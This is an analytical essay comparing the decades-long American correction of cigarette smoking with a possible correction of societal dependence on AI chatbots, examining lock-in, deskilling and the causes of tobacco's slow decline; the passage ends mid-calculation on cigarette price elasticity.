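# Whether a decades-long correction like tobacco control is fast enough for AI dependence

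## The question and the argument behind it

Smoking in the United States is a well-documented case of a society reducing a popular and profitable habit without banning it, even though smokers continued to enjoy it. *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook* (Stobbe, 2026) reports that 42 percent of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s and 9 percent in 2025. According to the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), the evidence linking cigarettes to lung cancer was already abundant and coherent by the early 1950s. *Smoking prevalence*, the share of adults who currently smoke cigarettes, took about fifty years from then to fall by half.

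Since late 2022, many people have taken up AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write, program, advise and look things up on request. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, cite estimates of more than a billion users of such systems. They are among the researchers who worry that people who rely on these tools will lose abilities or never acquire them. If the harm proves real and widespread, a society might correct it as it corrected smoking, by keeping the product and reducing the damage over decades. The question is whether such a slow correction would come in time, or whether firms, institutions and individuals would by then have handed over so much to AI that going back was no longer practical.

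### Basic terms

*Delegation* means handing a task or decision to an AI system instead of doing it oneself or giving it to another person. The everyday cases are small, as in the written accounts that Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) collected from 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 for *Always Want to Use it for Everything*. One user no longer took the time to research an exercise routine and had ChatGPT do it.

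*AI dependence* is a state in which a person, firm or institution can no longer do a task acceptably without AI, or can do so only with unbearable effort or expense. One survey participant, for example, could not start a project without first brainstorming with a chatbot. Dependence is judged by the ability that remains without the tool, so heavy use alone does not establish it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, does not count very long conversations, or consulting a chatbot across many areas of life, as dependency if the user still functions independently. A person can also be dependent without making mistakes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes overreliance, a failure of judgment in a particular instance, from overdependence, a pattern of substituting the machine for one's own judgment and learning.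 A lawyer who carefully checks every AI draft may never over-rely on one, but after some years may still be unable to write a brief without AI.

Dependence in this sense is not necessarily harmful. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (2026), a study of software engineers, treats it as a functional adaptation whose consequences vary with the task and with how much of the work the machine takes over. Chalkidis and Søgaard give the example of an adult who already knows arithmetic and loses little or no ability by using a calculator. The worry is *deskilling*, which means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it. A programmer surveyed by Milton and colleagues had noticed this happening as reviewing code replaced writing it.

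AI dependence also differs from addiction. Of the 290 young adults, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, yet on average they disagreed with the statements in existing dependence scales, several of which ask about distress at losing access. These self-reports measure what people notice about themselves, not how much skill they have lost, but they suggest that a person can feel unable to manage without a tool even if they don't crave it. Firms can also be dependent, although they don't have cravings.

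*Lock-in* occurs when a choice has become so hard to reverse that people stick with it even when most of them would prefer not to. In car-dependent suburbs, for example, shops, schools and offices are miles apart, so a household that would rather walk still needs a car, and no household can change that alone.

A *correction cycle* is the sequence of evidence, advocacy, regulation and changed habits by which a society reduces a widespread harm. In the case of smoking in restaurants, researchers showed that secondhand smoke was harmful, campaigners pressed for bans, legislatures passed them, and smokers got used to stepping outside.

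### Where the argument comes from

The programmer and investor Paul Graham raised the worry about speed early, in his essay *The Acceleration of Addictiveness* (Graham, 2010). He argued that technological progress makes things do more of what people want, and that the process that improves solar cells is the same one that turned opium into heroin. Because progress accelerates, he expected people to like more and more things too much. Societies do develop what Graham called "social antibodies", or customs that make people careful with a product. He gave the example of cigarettes. His childhood home had ashtrays, although neither of his parents smoked, because guests expected them. By 2010, smokers were standing in small huddles outside office buildings. He wrote that this shift took "on the order of 100 years", and that unless such customs can form faster, people will be less and less able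 to rely on them for protection.

Graham appears to count his hundred years from the first spread of cigarettes, while the fifty years of the tobacco comparison run from the causal evidence, so the two figures do not conflict. His is an essayist's rough estimate from one product, reliable at most to its order of magnitude. He also notes that existing things can become more addictive while people are already using them, which is how he became addicted to the internet. Chatbots fit this description because their makers replace the underlying models every few months, and a custom that suits this year's product may not suit the next. Graham claims that legislation against smoking could not have happened had customs not already changed. If he is right, a legislature cannot do much to speed up a correction. In the Surgeon General's account, scientific evidence played a larger part in changing the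 norms, which leaves more room for deliberate effort. Graham allowed in a footnote that a society might, as an exception, mass-produce customs. He suspected that the revival of evangelical Christianity in the United States was partly a reaction of this kind to drugs, and he thought the remedy had wide side effects.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the same metaphor to AI in a few lines on "cultural antibodies". Their larger hypothesis is that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. They write that over recent decades society has "slowly and painfully" become aware of the dangers of spam, online radicalization, and addiction to video games and social media. They expect AI to bring subtler forms of all of these, such as realistic faked video and romantic chatbots that people find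 enchanting, and they expect a broad understanding of how to handle them to take time to develop. They add that AI systems can generate and test ideas, stories and images far faster than people can, so harmful patterns might appear faster than societies learn to recognize them.

Kulveit and colleagues go beyond Graham by arguing that AI changes the culture in which resistance to it would have to form. Tobacco companies also spent decades and a great deal of money shaping public attitudes, and the paper uses that campaign as an example of economic power influencing culture and policy. But AI can also produce culture directly, for example by writing newspaper columns about AI, which cigarettes could not do. The paper offers arguments without measurements, and it does not estimate how long a cultural antibody takes to form. Spam, which is on its list, is a mildly encouraging case because, although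 it never went away, most people learned to spot the crude kind within years, well short of Graham's century.

Neither source quite explains why a late correction should fail. People can give up cigarettes at any time, and a country that acts late still saves lives. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, supplies the missing step with the "dilemma of control" he described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow", as quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

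Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's own example of the motor car. In 1908 the design and use of cars were easy to change, but no one could have predicted air pollution or the problems with lead in gasoline. Those effects are now obvious, but change is hard, partly because technologies come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a political reason as well, which is that established technologies gather constituencies with an interest in keeping them. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge also blamed competition, because rivals can become so absorbed in improving the same technology that they stop exploring alternatives.

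Croy objects that the dilemma is too stark, because knowledge of a technology's effects and the difficulty of changing it both grow gradually. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, because people had decades of experience with something similar. The objection is also reasonable for AI, since earlier office software, aircraft autopilots and social media offer some guide to what happens when people hand over tasks or attention to machines, although how good a guide remains uncertain.

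### The premises

Put together, these ideas give the following argument.

1. Smoking took about fifty years to correct after researchers had strong evidence that it causes lung cancer.
2. AI dependence would need a similar correction cycle.
3. Without special effort, that cycle would take a comparable time.
4. Delegation to AI becomes hard to reverse sooner than that.

Therefore a correction on tobacco's schedule would come too late.

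The conclusion is only that a correction would come too late if it took fifty years, not that it will take that long. Each premise could be false independently of the others. The history behind premise 1 is fairly secure if "correct" means greatly reduce rather than eliminate, since about one American adult in eleven still smokes. Premise 2 requires that AI dependence be harmful enough to need correcting. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a rival view, the "extended mind" of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which holds that a reliable tool becomes an external part of a person's thinking. Someone who accepts this view may see many cases of dependence as no worse than wearing glasses.

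Premise 3 generalizes from a single, unusual case, in which an industry worked for decades to discredit the evidence against its product. A harm with weaker defenders might be corrected sooner. But AI dependence might take longer to correct, because nobody can identify a missing ability to reason through a contract as confidently as a pathologist can identify a lung tumor.

The argument depends most on premise 4, and tobacco history provides almost no evidence about it, because nonsmokers never became scarce in the way that people trained to do a task without AI might. The most serious objection is that organizations adopt new technology slowly. If delegation to AI takes decades to spread through hospitals, courts and factories, a correction that takes decades may be fast enough.

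### A test with two durations

Premises 3 and 4 compare two lengths of time. *Correction time* is the number of years from the first strong causal evidence of a harm to a large fall in it. *Lock-in time* is the number of years until delegation to AI reaches lock-in in a given domain, such as bookkeeping or radiology. A correction comes too late if

correction time > lock-in time.

The time a correction takes and the time left before lock-in must be measured from the same date, and the natural choice is when strong evidence of harm appears. In an invented case, people in some profession begin delegating to AI in year 0, good evidence of harm arrives in year 8, and lock-in sets in at year 25. That leaves 17 years for a correction. One that takes fifty years ends in year 58, 33 years too late, while one that takes ten ends in year 18, seven years before lock-in. Slow research reduces the margin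 just as slow legislation does. The answer can also differ between domains, so it may never be right to conclude that it is too late for AI dependence in general.

The test needs two qualifications. First, the stages of a correction overlap, and some of its benefits arrive before it is complete. The U.S. Surgeon General report shows cigarette consumption per adult falling in most years from the early 1970s. Second, the time a correction takes and the time until lock-in affect each other. A partial measure in year ten, such as a rule that trainee doctors must read some scans unaided, would reduce the harm and could also delay lock-in by preserving the skill. Conversely, the more a profession delegates, the more people have a stake in the arrangement and the harder they will resist changing it, which lengthens the correction. Treating the two durations as fixed and independent therefore probably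 understates the value of acting early, even modestly.

Lock-in is also a matter of degree. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. He considered a decision easy to correct when people can discover the mistake quickly and cheaply and then undo it at little expense. Croy objected that nobody can estimate such costs in the early days of a technology, and any date proposed for AI lock-in today deserves the same suspicion. But the idea does show what to look for. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a related point about human control. Delegation is not by itself a permanent loss of control, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A tax office, for example, might keep the decision rights, with full legal power to switch off its AI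 system, but have no replacement for it because the office no longer employs anyone who can assess a return.

So the practical question behind the inequality is how hard AI dependence would be to reverse when the correction arrives. A company that abandons AI bookkeeping after three years can rehire people who remember the work, but after thirty years it may first have to find someone who can teach it.

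## How long it took to bring smoking down

According to Premise 1, correcting smoking took about fifty years. That is right for the United States if the count starts in 1950 and stops when smoking prevalence had halved. Other reasonable choices give anywhere from thirteen years to more than seventy, and British doctors halved their smoking in under twenty years.

### How the cigarette spread

Nineteenth-century smokers mostly used pipes and cigars, which manufactured cigarettes gradually replaced. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) reports that the average British adult smoked one cigarette a day in 1905, two in 1915, four in 1933 and six in 1941. Men smoked most of them. From 1939 the armed forces provided cheap cigarettes to conscripts, many of whom kept the habit for decades. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates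 that annual consumption rose from 54 cigarettes per adult in 1900 to a peak of 4,345 in 1963, or about twelve a day.

Smoking in the United States took some six decades to peak. Chatbots passed a billion users within about four years of late 2022, but the comparison is loose because the user count includes people who rely on them very little.

Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so the deaths came long after people took up smoking. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill noted that recorded deaths from the disease in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some specialists attributed the rise to better diagnosis. Others suspected car exhaust and dust from tarred roads. According to Thun's *When truth is unwelcome*, Doll and Hill, both smokers, at first leaned toward that second explanation.

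### The evidence of 1950

Five case-control studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared within nine months in 1950. A case-control study compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Ernest Wynder, a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a surgeon, carried out the largest American one. Only 1.3 percent of the 605 men with lung cancer they studied were nonsmokers, compared with 14.6 percent of other male hospital patients of similar age. Just over half of the men with cancer smoked more than twenty cigarettes a day, compared with 19 percent of the others.

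Doll and Hill worked with twenty London hospitals. Their interviewers questioned 709 patients with lung cancer and 709 patients with diseases other than cancer, matching each pair by sex, age group and, where possible, hospital. They counted as a smoker anyone who had ever smoked a cigarette a day for a year. Among the men with lung cancer there were 647 smokers and 2 nonsmokers, and among the male controls 622 smokers and 27 nonsmokers. The association is easier to see as a ratio of ratios:

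(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14

For a fairly rare disease, this odds ratio approximates how many times more likely smokers are than nonsmokers to develop it. Statisticians had not yet worked out how to interpret it in 1950, but Thun later calculated the same value and considers it too high to dismiss as bias. The exact value is uncertain because it depends on only two nonsmokers with cancer. But the difference itself is not in doubt, since chance alone would produce one this large less than once in a million trials.

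Interviewers who knew the diagnosis might have pressed the cancer patients harder about their smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this because some of those patients turned out not to have lung cancer. Their smoking histories resembled the controls', which would not have happened if the interviewers' expectations had shaped the answers. The risk also rose with the amount smoked. In an estimate they called speculative, Doll and Hill put the risk at 25 or more cigarettes a day at perhaps fifty times the nonsmoker's. Patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who did not, which did not fit the other results, but Doll and Hill still concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing lung cancer.

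Most doctors and scientists, many of them smokers, found the studies provocative rather than conclusive. A case-control study also relies on sick people's memories, so the next step was to ask healthy people about their smoking and see who later became ill. In October 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to the doctors of the United Kingdom, and 34,439 men sent usable replies. Doctors were convenient subjects because they had to stay on the medical register to practice, which made their deaths easy to trace. By 1954 this British Doctors Study had confirmed that lung cancer was more common among smokers.

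The study ran until 2001, and the estimated harm grew as it went on. After twenty years, Doll and Peto (1976) estimated in *Mortality in relation to smoking* that smoking would kill between a third and a half of cigarette smokers. After fifty years, the estimate was about half of persistent smokers born in the 1900s and about two thirds of those born in the 1920s. Nobody could have measured the full harm much earlier, because no large population had yet smoked heavily from youth to old age. The evidence in 1950 was strong enough to justify action, but it was far from a full account of the damage.

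### Where to start the clock

The best date for the first strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer is 1950. The date could also be 1954, when the evidence was confirmed, or 1939 by a looser standard. In 1939 the German physician Franz Müller found 3 nonsmokers among 86 men with lung cancer and 14 among 86 healthy men, but Doll and Hill thought that studies of this size could not settle the matter.

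The other common starting point is January 1964, when a committee of ten experts appointed by Surgeon General Luther Terry reported, after reviewing more than 7,000 articles, that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Starting there makes the correction look faster because it leaves out fourteen years when the evidence was already in print and American cigarette consumption was climbing to its peak. Those years should count if the question is how long a society takes to act on what its researchers know.

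| Year | Event | Years after 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | British Doctors Study confirms the link with lung cancer | 4 |
| 1964 | Surgeon General's committee reports | 14 |
| 1966 | First warning labels on American cigarette packs | 16 |
| 1971 | American ban on broadcast cigarette advertising takes effect | 21 |
| 1975 | Minnesota restricts smoking in most indoor public places, the first broad statewide law | 25 |
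| 1998 | Largest cigarette makers settle with 46 states, agreeing to payments and marketing limits | 48 |
| 2005 | World Health Organization's tobacco control convention enters into force | 55 |

### From 42 percent to 9 percent

The American figures come from the National Health Interview Survey, in which government interviewers ask a large sample of adults about their health. The survey counts people as current smokers if they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives and now smoke every day or some days. People may understate their smoking, and fewer than half of those approached now take part, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point mean little, but the long-term trend is clear enough.

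Prevalence was 42.4 percent in 1965. Agaku (2026), in *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults, 2023–2024*, calculates that it fell from 10.8 percent in 2023 to 9.9 percent in 2024, its first year in single digits. The preliminary figure for 2025 is about 9 percent. If the fall from 42 to 9 percent over sixty years had been perfectly regular, the share remaining from one year to the next would be

(9 ÷ 42)^(1/60) ≈ 0.975

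Smoking declined by about 2.5 percent a year. At that rate it halves every 27 years, so starting from 1965 it would have halved by 1992.

Smoking did not fall to half its 1965 level until 2004, when the survey recorded a rate of 20.9 percent. That was 39 years after the 1965 figure and 54 years after the 1950 studies, hence the "about fifty years." Cigarette consumption fell at a similar pace. The CDC estimates that Americans smoked 2,261 cigarettes per adult in 1998, slightly more than half the 1963 peak.

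The average of 2.5 percent is misleading because the decline was slower than that for forty years and then faster.

| Period | Smoking prevalence | Percentage points lost per year | Proportional fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1985 | 42.4% to 30.1% | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 1985–2005 | 30.1% to 20.9% | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| 2005–2015 | 20.9% to 15.1% | 0.6 | 3.2% |
| 2015–2025 | 15.1% to about 9% | 0.6 | about 5% |

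The share of adults who smoke fell by roughly half a percentage point a year in each period, with no steep drop after either the 1964 report or the 1998 settlement. Measured as a share of the remaining smokers, the annual decline has roughly tripled, and at the pace of the past decade smoking would halve in about fourteen years. The first measure is more useful for judging how soon a new correction would show large results, because a new correction starts with a large number of users and a slow early pace.

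### Other finish lines

Halving is a convenient but arbitrary mark. Consumption per adult stopped rising in 1963, only 13 years after the 1950 studies provided the first strong evidence. Prevalence did not drop below 10 percent until 2024, 74 years after those studies and 60 years after the Surgeon General's committee reported.

If the danger is that people will keep delegating more to AI until they can no longer reverse it, halting the growth might be enough, and the relevant precedent would be the thirteen years it took to halt the growth of smoking. If AI had already displaced the people who could do the work, a halt would come too late, and only a large reversal would count as a correction.

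Measured by deaths, the correction takes even longer. Doll and colleagues note that the full effect of a rise in youth smoking on national death rates can take more than fifty years to appear. Individual smokers who quit benefit sooner. Those in the study who stopped at about age 50 gained roughly six years of life compared with those who continued, and those who stopped at 30 gained about ten, avoiding nearly all of the extra risk.

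### Faster and slower populations

The British doctors cut their smoking much faster than the American public did. Their average consumption fell from 9.1 cigarettes a day in 1951 to 5.0 in 1966 and 3.6 in 1971. It had halved by about 1968, eighteen years after Doll and Hill's first paper. Part of the drop came from the deaths of heavier smokers, but Doll and Peto found that most of it came from doctors changing their habits. Other British men made no comparable change, so the doctors went from smoking 88 percent as much as men of the same age in 1951 to 37 percent as much twenty years later.

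*Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 1994) followed the male doctors who were still alive in 1990. Among them, cigarette smoking fell from 53 percent in 1951 to 7 percent in 1990. That is a halving about every thirteen years, twice as fast as the American average. The doctors may not be typical even of their profession. A third of those who received the first questionnaire did not respond, and the nonrespondents smoked somewhat more. Those who took part also knew that the study was examining whether tobacco was killing them, which may have encouraged some to quit.

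Still, the doctors lived in the same country as everyone else, could buy the same cigarettes and had the same physical addiction to overcome. Their record is therefore evidence against treating fifty years as the minimum time needed to give up a popular and addictive product. It is weaker evidence that a whole society could quit as quickly, because doctors had professional reasons to follow the research and saw lung cancer patients at work, and most smokers had neither advantage.

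British men in general came in between. Doll and colleagues report that 70 percent of those born around 1920 smoked manufactured cigarettes in 1950, and 29 percent in 1985. If the rate fell by the same proportion each year, it would have halved by the late 1970s, some 27 years after the 1950 studies. That is faster than the American decline, but the figures follow one generation as it ages. Its smokers could quit or die, and hardly any new ones joined, whereas a national figure also includes each year's new teenage smokers.

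Smoking rates also differ widely within the United States. Agaku found that 2.9 percent of adults with a graduate education smoked in 2024, compared with 28.7 percent of those whose highest qualification was a high school equivalency certificate. The second figure is roughly the national rate in the late 1980s. This is a reason to expect a correction to AI dependence to finish at very different times in different occupations and classes.

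Worldwide, the correction is far from finished. More than a billion people still use tobacco, and the international convention on tobacco control came into force only in 2005. In 2004, Doll and colleagues estimated that about 30 percent of young adults worldwide took up smoking, and warned that tobacco would cause about a billion deaths this century unless large numbers of smokers quit. A fifty-year correction in one rich country is therefore a fairly favorable precedent for AI, which companies also sell nearly everywhere.

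### Upkeep

Keeping smoking down also takes continued work, because every year a new group of teenagers becomes old enough to start. Some of them now start with e-cigarettes instead. In 2024 only 3.4 percent of Americans aged 18 to 24 smoked cigarettes, but 14.8 percent used e-cigarettes. Counting every product in the survey, 18.8 percent of American adults, nearly 48 million people, still used tobacco, almost twice the share who smoked cigarettes. E-cigarettes don't expose their users to the smoke of burning tobacco, so this is a smaller failure than if the same number had started smoking. But if the harm is defined as dependence on nicotine rather than as smoking, the United States has corrected much less of it.

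The federal government has cut some of the programs that helped reduce smoking. Yolonda Richardson, who heads the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, told Stobbe that the Trump administration's cuts had eliminated the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health and its advertising campaign "Tips from Former Smokers". She cited estimates that the campaign had helped more than a million people quit. Agaku, who credits the office with coordinating much of the past progress, adds that the government no longer routinely publishes adult smoking figures. He tried to fill that gap by analyzing the survey's raw data.

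Smoking has not rebounded so far. The preliminary 2025 figure is the lowest on record, although one year is too short for the loss of a prevention program to show up in the number of adult smokers. The official target for 2030 is 6.1 percent, and Agaku thinks the country might reach it if the latest decline continues. But the drop between 2023 and 2024 was unusually large. At the past decade's average decline of 0.6 points a year, prevalence would be about 6.0 percent in 2030, so even a modest slowdown would mean missing the target eighty years after the first strong evidence against smoking.

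## Why the decline of smoking took so long

British doctors halved their smoking in about eighteen years, while the American public took 54, so nicotine alone can't explain the delay. Some of the delay was natural, in that it would have occurred even if everyone had acted honestly on what they knew. Tobacco companies manufactured much of the rest. A natural delay would slow a correction of AI dependence only if the same mechanism were at work, but any industry with enough money and motive can try to manufacture delay. The causes overlapped, so their separate lengths add up to far more than 54 years.

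### Decades between the first cigarette and the illness

Alton Ochsner, an American chest surgeon, recalled that as a medical student in 1910 he was called to watch an autopsy on a lung cancer patient because the disease was so rare. According to the U.S. Surgeon General, he had seen enough cases by 1939 to suspect cigarettes. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (Jha, 2020) puts average American consumption at one cigarette a day in 1910, four in 1930 and ten in 1950, so in 1939 most of the damage from heavier smoking was still to come.

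*Latency period of lung cancer in relation to tobacco smoking in Korea* (Bui, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured the time between starting to smoke and developing lung cancer in nearly 30,000 smokers whose cancer appeared between 2011 and 2022, using their earlier answers to work out when each had started. The average was 42.6 years for men and 34.4 for women. These averages reflect that most people start smoking young and that lung cancer is mainly a disease of old age. They are not minimum times, and individual cases varied by more than a decade either way.

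The delay between starting to smoke and dying of lung cancer is longer for an individual than the delay between the peaks in smoking and lung cancer deaths for a whole population. Smoking among Korean men peaked around 1985 and their lung cancer deaths around 2000. The gap was only about 15 years because many of the men who smoked in the peak year had already done so for decades. Among men in the United States, the gap was nearly thirty years.

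Because smokers usually fell ill long after they started, a thirty-year-old smoker who felt well, and whose friends did too, could not learn of the danger from experience. The delay also helped the industry argue that smoking did not cause disease. According to Jha, an early American study of a million people found no marked increase in risk among women, few of whom had started smoking in adolescence. Tobacco companies cited this finding as evidence for their claim.

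This delay was natural and lasted roughly forty years, from about 1910 to 1950, before the 54-year count begins. AI dependence might share only part of this delay. An adult's skill could fade within months or years of disuse, but the effects on children who never acquire a skill might not be clear until they are grown.

### From the first studies to official acceptance

From 1950 to the Surgeon General's committee report of 1964, the delay was partly due to a dispute about method. The British pathologist Ernest Kennaway had already published statistical correlations that pointed to cigarettes in 1947. *Medicine and the Public*, a history of British smoking policy, explains that his work carried little weight because statistical explanations lacked legitimacy at the time. Researchers on infectious disease could look for a single organism and study it in a laboratory, but nobody could run the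 equivalent experiment on people and cigarettes. Some critics also insisted that a true cause must be uniquely linked to its disease, a standard smoking did not meet because some nonsmokers get lung cancer. Self-interest may also have played a part, since about 80 percent of British doctors smoked in the 1950s.

The 1964 committee answered the objection with five criteria for judging whether an association is causal. It asked whether different studies agreed, how strong the association was, how specific it was to the disease, whether the exposure came first, and whether the association fitted what was known about the disease. Epidemiologists had to develop this way of reasoning, which made some delay unavoidable.

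Much of the scientific work, however, was finished well before 1964. In 1954 the American Cancer Society announced the first results from a study of 180,000 men, in which heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of nonsmokers. Five years later the statistician Jerome Cornfield and several colleagues reviewed the remaining criticisms and wrote, in a passage the U.S. Surgeon General quoted, that the same evidence about a new substance would generally be regarded as beyond dispute. Cigarettes were different because hundreds of millions of adults were already addicted and a large industry was skilled at persuasion.

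The four years up to the confirming studies of 1954 can fairly be called natural delay, and the next ten years mixed delay. AI dependence would probably involve both kinds. Many of the people who will judge the evidence use AI in their own work, much as doctors in 1950 smoked.

### The campaign of doubt

In December 1953 the presidents of the leading American cigarette companies met to plan a joint response to the health scare. The Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, summarizes the lower courts' later finding that the companies agreed not to advertise their own cigarettes as less risky than a rival's. Without that agreement, competition might have exposed the danger, because a company with a milder product would have had a reason to talk about it.

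On January 4, 1954, cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promised that the companies would pay for research. By then the companies had documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke. American consumption had dipped slightly during the lung cancer scare, but by 1961 it was a fifth higher per person than in 1954.

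The companies only had to keep open the question of whether cigarettes were safe, and they maintained for more than forty years that it was unsettled. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the aim was to give smokers "a psychological crutch" for continuing to smoke. The companies put more than $600 million into the Tobacco Institute, which spoke publicly for them, denied the link between smoking and disease, and attacked scientists who asserted it. Company lawyers directed research programs designed to give favorable results, and the industry then cited the findings as independent.

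The companies also sold "light" cigarettes to smokers who might otherwise have quit. Testing machines recorded less tar because small holes in the filter let in air. Jha notes that smokers covered the holes with their lips or fingers and inhaled filtered cigarettes more deeply.

In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer rose from 41 percent in 1954 to 64 percent in 1969 and 94 percent in 1990, according to Blizzard's *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*. It took 36 years for a minority view to become nearly universal. Nobody can say how fast opinion would have changed without the tobacco industry's campaign, because there was no similar country without a tobacco industry to compare.

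Doubt was only one obstacle, because many people smoked despite accepting that smoking causes cancer. In 1972, 70 percent of Americans accepted the link with lung cancer, and 43 percent had smoked in the past week. Even if everyone in the other 30 percent smoked, at least 13 percent of Americans smoked despite accepting the link. That is nearly a third of all smokers, and the true share was probably much higher.

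### What the courts added

Whistleblowers and lawsuits made the companies' internal documents public in the 1990s. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes the first published research on them, in 1995, as a turning point. Officials in many countries had treated tobacco companies as partners and accepted voluntary codes on marketing and labels. A 1989 planning document for a large British tobacco company showed that the industry knew these codes didn't work and promoted them to avoid binding rules.

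In 1994 Mississippi became the first American state to sue the tobacco industry for the cost of treating sick smokers. In the settlement that followed, the companies agreed to pay the states $206 billion. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts that the settlement also dissolved the Tobacco Institute and two industry research bodies.

The federal government brought its own case under a law written for organized crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for more than fifty years. Her opinion contains over 4,000 findings of fact, and the companies' lawyer told the appeals court that they were not challenging any of them. She ordered the companies to publish corrective statements. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, appeals and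 delays kept these out of newspapers and off television until 2017 and 2018, more than sixty years after the Frank Statement.

Smoking in the United States had halved two years before the judgment. The documents did more for the correction than the judgment did, because they came out earlier and changed how officials dealt with the industry. The organized campaign was entirely manufactured and lasted 44 years, from the Frank Statement in 1954 to the 1998 settlement.

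### Political protection

Cigarettes also had defenders who were not part of the conspiracy. Governments collected tobacco taxes, members of Congress from tobacco-growing states protected their farmers, and newspapers, broadcasters and medical journals depended partly on income from cigarette advertising. The American Medical Association stopped accepting cigarette advertisements in January 1954, but mainly because drug companies had complained that their own medical claims were scrutinized while cigarette makers' were not. The armed forces kept cigarettes in soldiers' rations until 1975, eleven years after the government reported on the danger of smoking.

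Philip Morris later used what it called a "sand in the gears" strategy to delay the Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of the risks of secondhand smoke (Landman and Glantz, 2009). Thomas Bliley, a congressman from the tobacco state of Virginia, helped carry it out. The strategy delayed the assessment by two and a half years, to December 1992, which is the clearest measurement of political delay.

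The rest is harder to quantify. American smoking began its steady decline around 1972, so political protection can account for some of the eight years after the 1964 report, as can addiction and continued doubt. That protection was partly unplanned and partly deliberate. Nobody planned for farmers and treasuries to depend on tobacco, but the companies used that dependence. AI has similar defenders in governments that expect it to bring economic growth and military strength, and in regions that host data centers.

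### Why harm to bystanders changed the politics

As long as smokers seemed to hurt only themselves, opponents of regulation could defend smoking as a private choice. That defense did not cover a waiter or flight attendant who breathed smoke through every shift. Second-hand smoke gave nonsmokers, who were always the majority of adults, their own grievance and gave employers a reason to act.

Public opinion and laws began to shift before there was strong evidence that secondhand smoke caused disease. In 1964, 52 percent of American adults, including a third of smokers, thought that smoking should be allowed in fewer places. By 1975, 70 percent did. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, but the first influential studies of lung cancer in nonsmokers married to smokers did not appear until 1981. This partly supports Graham's view that customs change before laws. Annoyance at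 smoke was enough to get separate sections on airplanes, but evidence of disease made it much easier to argue for banning smoking altogether, first on flights and in offices and eventually in bars.

The European Environment Agency finds that from the 1970s the tobacco industry influenced how data on second-hand smoke were collected, interpreted and published, repeating its methods of the 1950s. The companies set up a Center for Indoor Air Research in a way meant to hide their involvement, and its influential papers did not mention the connection.

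Mississippi's lawsuit rested on similar reasoning. Tobacco companies could argue that a smoker who sued had chosen the risk, but they couldn't say the same of the state, which was paying smokers' hospital bills. A comparable change in the politics of AI dependence would need identifiable victims other than the users, such as patients harmed when an AI system failed and their doctor could no longer treat them without it.

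### Addiction and the turnover of generations

Nicotine made quitting hard even for people who accepted the evidence. Jha reports that between 2000 and 2015 the share of American adults who smoked fell by 34 percent, but those who still smoked daily cut their consumption by only about a fifth. The addiction was partly a result of how cigarettes were made. Changes in curing and processing made cigarette smoke easier to inhale than pipe or cigar smoke, and the courts found that the companies had manipulated nicotine to sustain addiction.

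Judging by the British doctors, nicotine alone probably accounts for less than 18 of the 54 years. AI dependence involves much less craving, but someone who has lost a skill would need time to relearn it before giving up the tool.

It took longer for younger nonsmokers to replace older smokers. According to the U.S. Surgeon General (2014), as many as 60 to 70 percent of young and middle-aged men and almost half of young women smoked in 1964. A man who was 25 that year did not turn 65 until 2004.

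A simple model shows how slowly turnover works. Suppose that adult life lasts sixty years, that 42 percent of every age group smokes, and that from some date nobody starts and nobody quits. After *t* years the smoking rate is

42% × (1 − *t* ÷ 60)

If no smokers quit and no new adults smoke, the smoking rate halves after thirty years. If new adults smoke at half the old rate, halving takes sixty years. The American smoking rate took 39 years to halve from 1965. Many young people were still starting during that time, so quitting must have caused a large part of the decline.

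Generational turnover naturally removed smokers from the population, but the companies slowed this effect by recruiting teenagers, whom they called "replacement smokers". With AI dependence, turnover may instead remove the people who have unaided skills, because the older generation is the one that learned to work without AI.

### What moved behavior, and by how much

Price is the best-measured influence. The *price elasticity* of demand is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by one percent. For cigarettes in rich countries it is usually put at about −0.4, so a 10 percent price increase reduces consumption by about 4 percent. If a tax raises the price of a pack from $8 to $10, consumption falls to

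(10 ÷ 8)^(−0.4) ≈ 0.91

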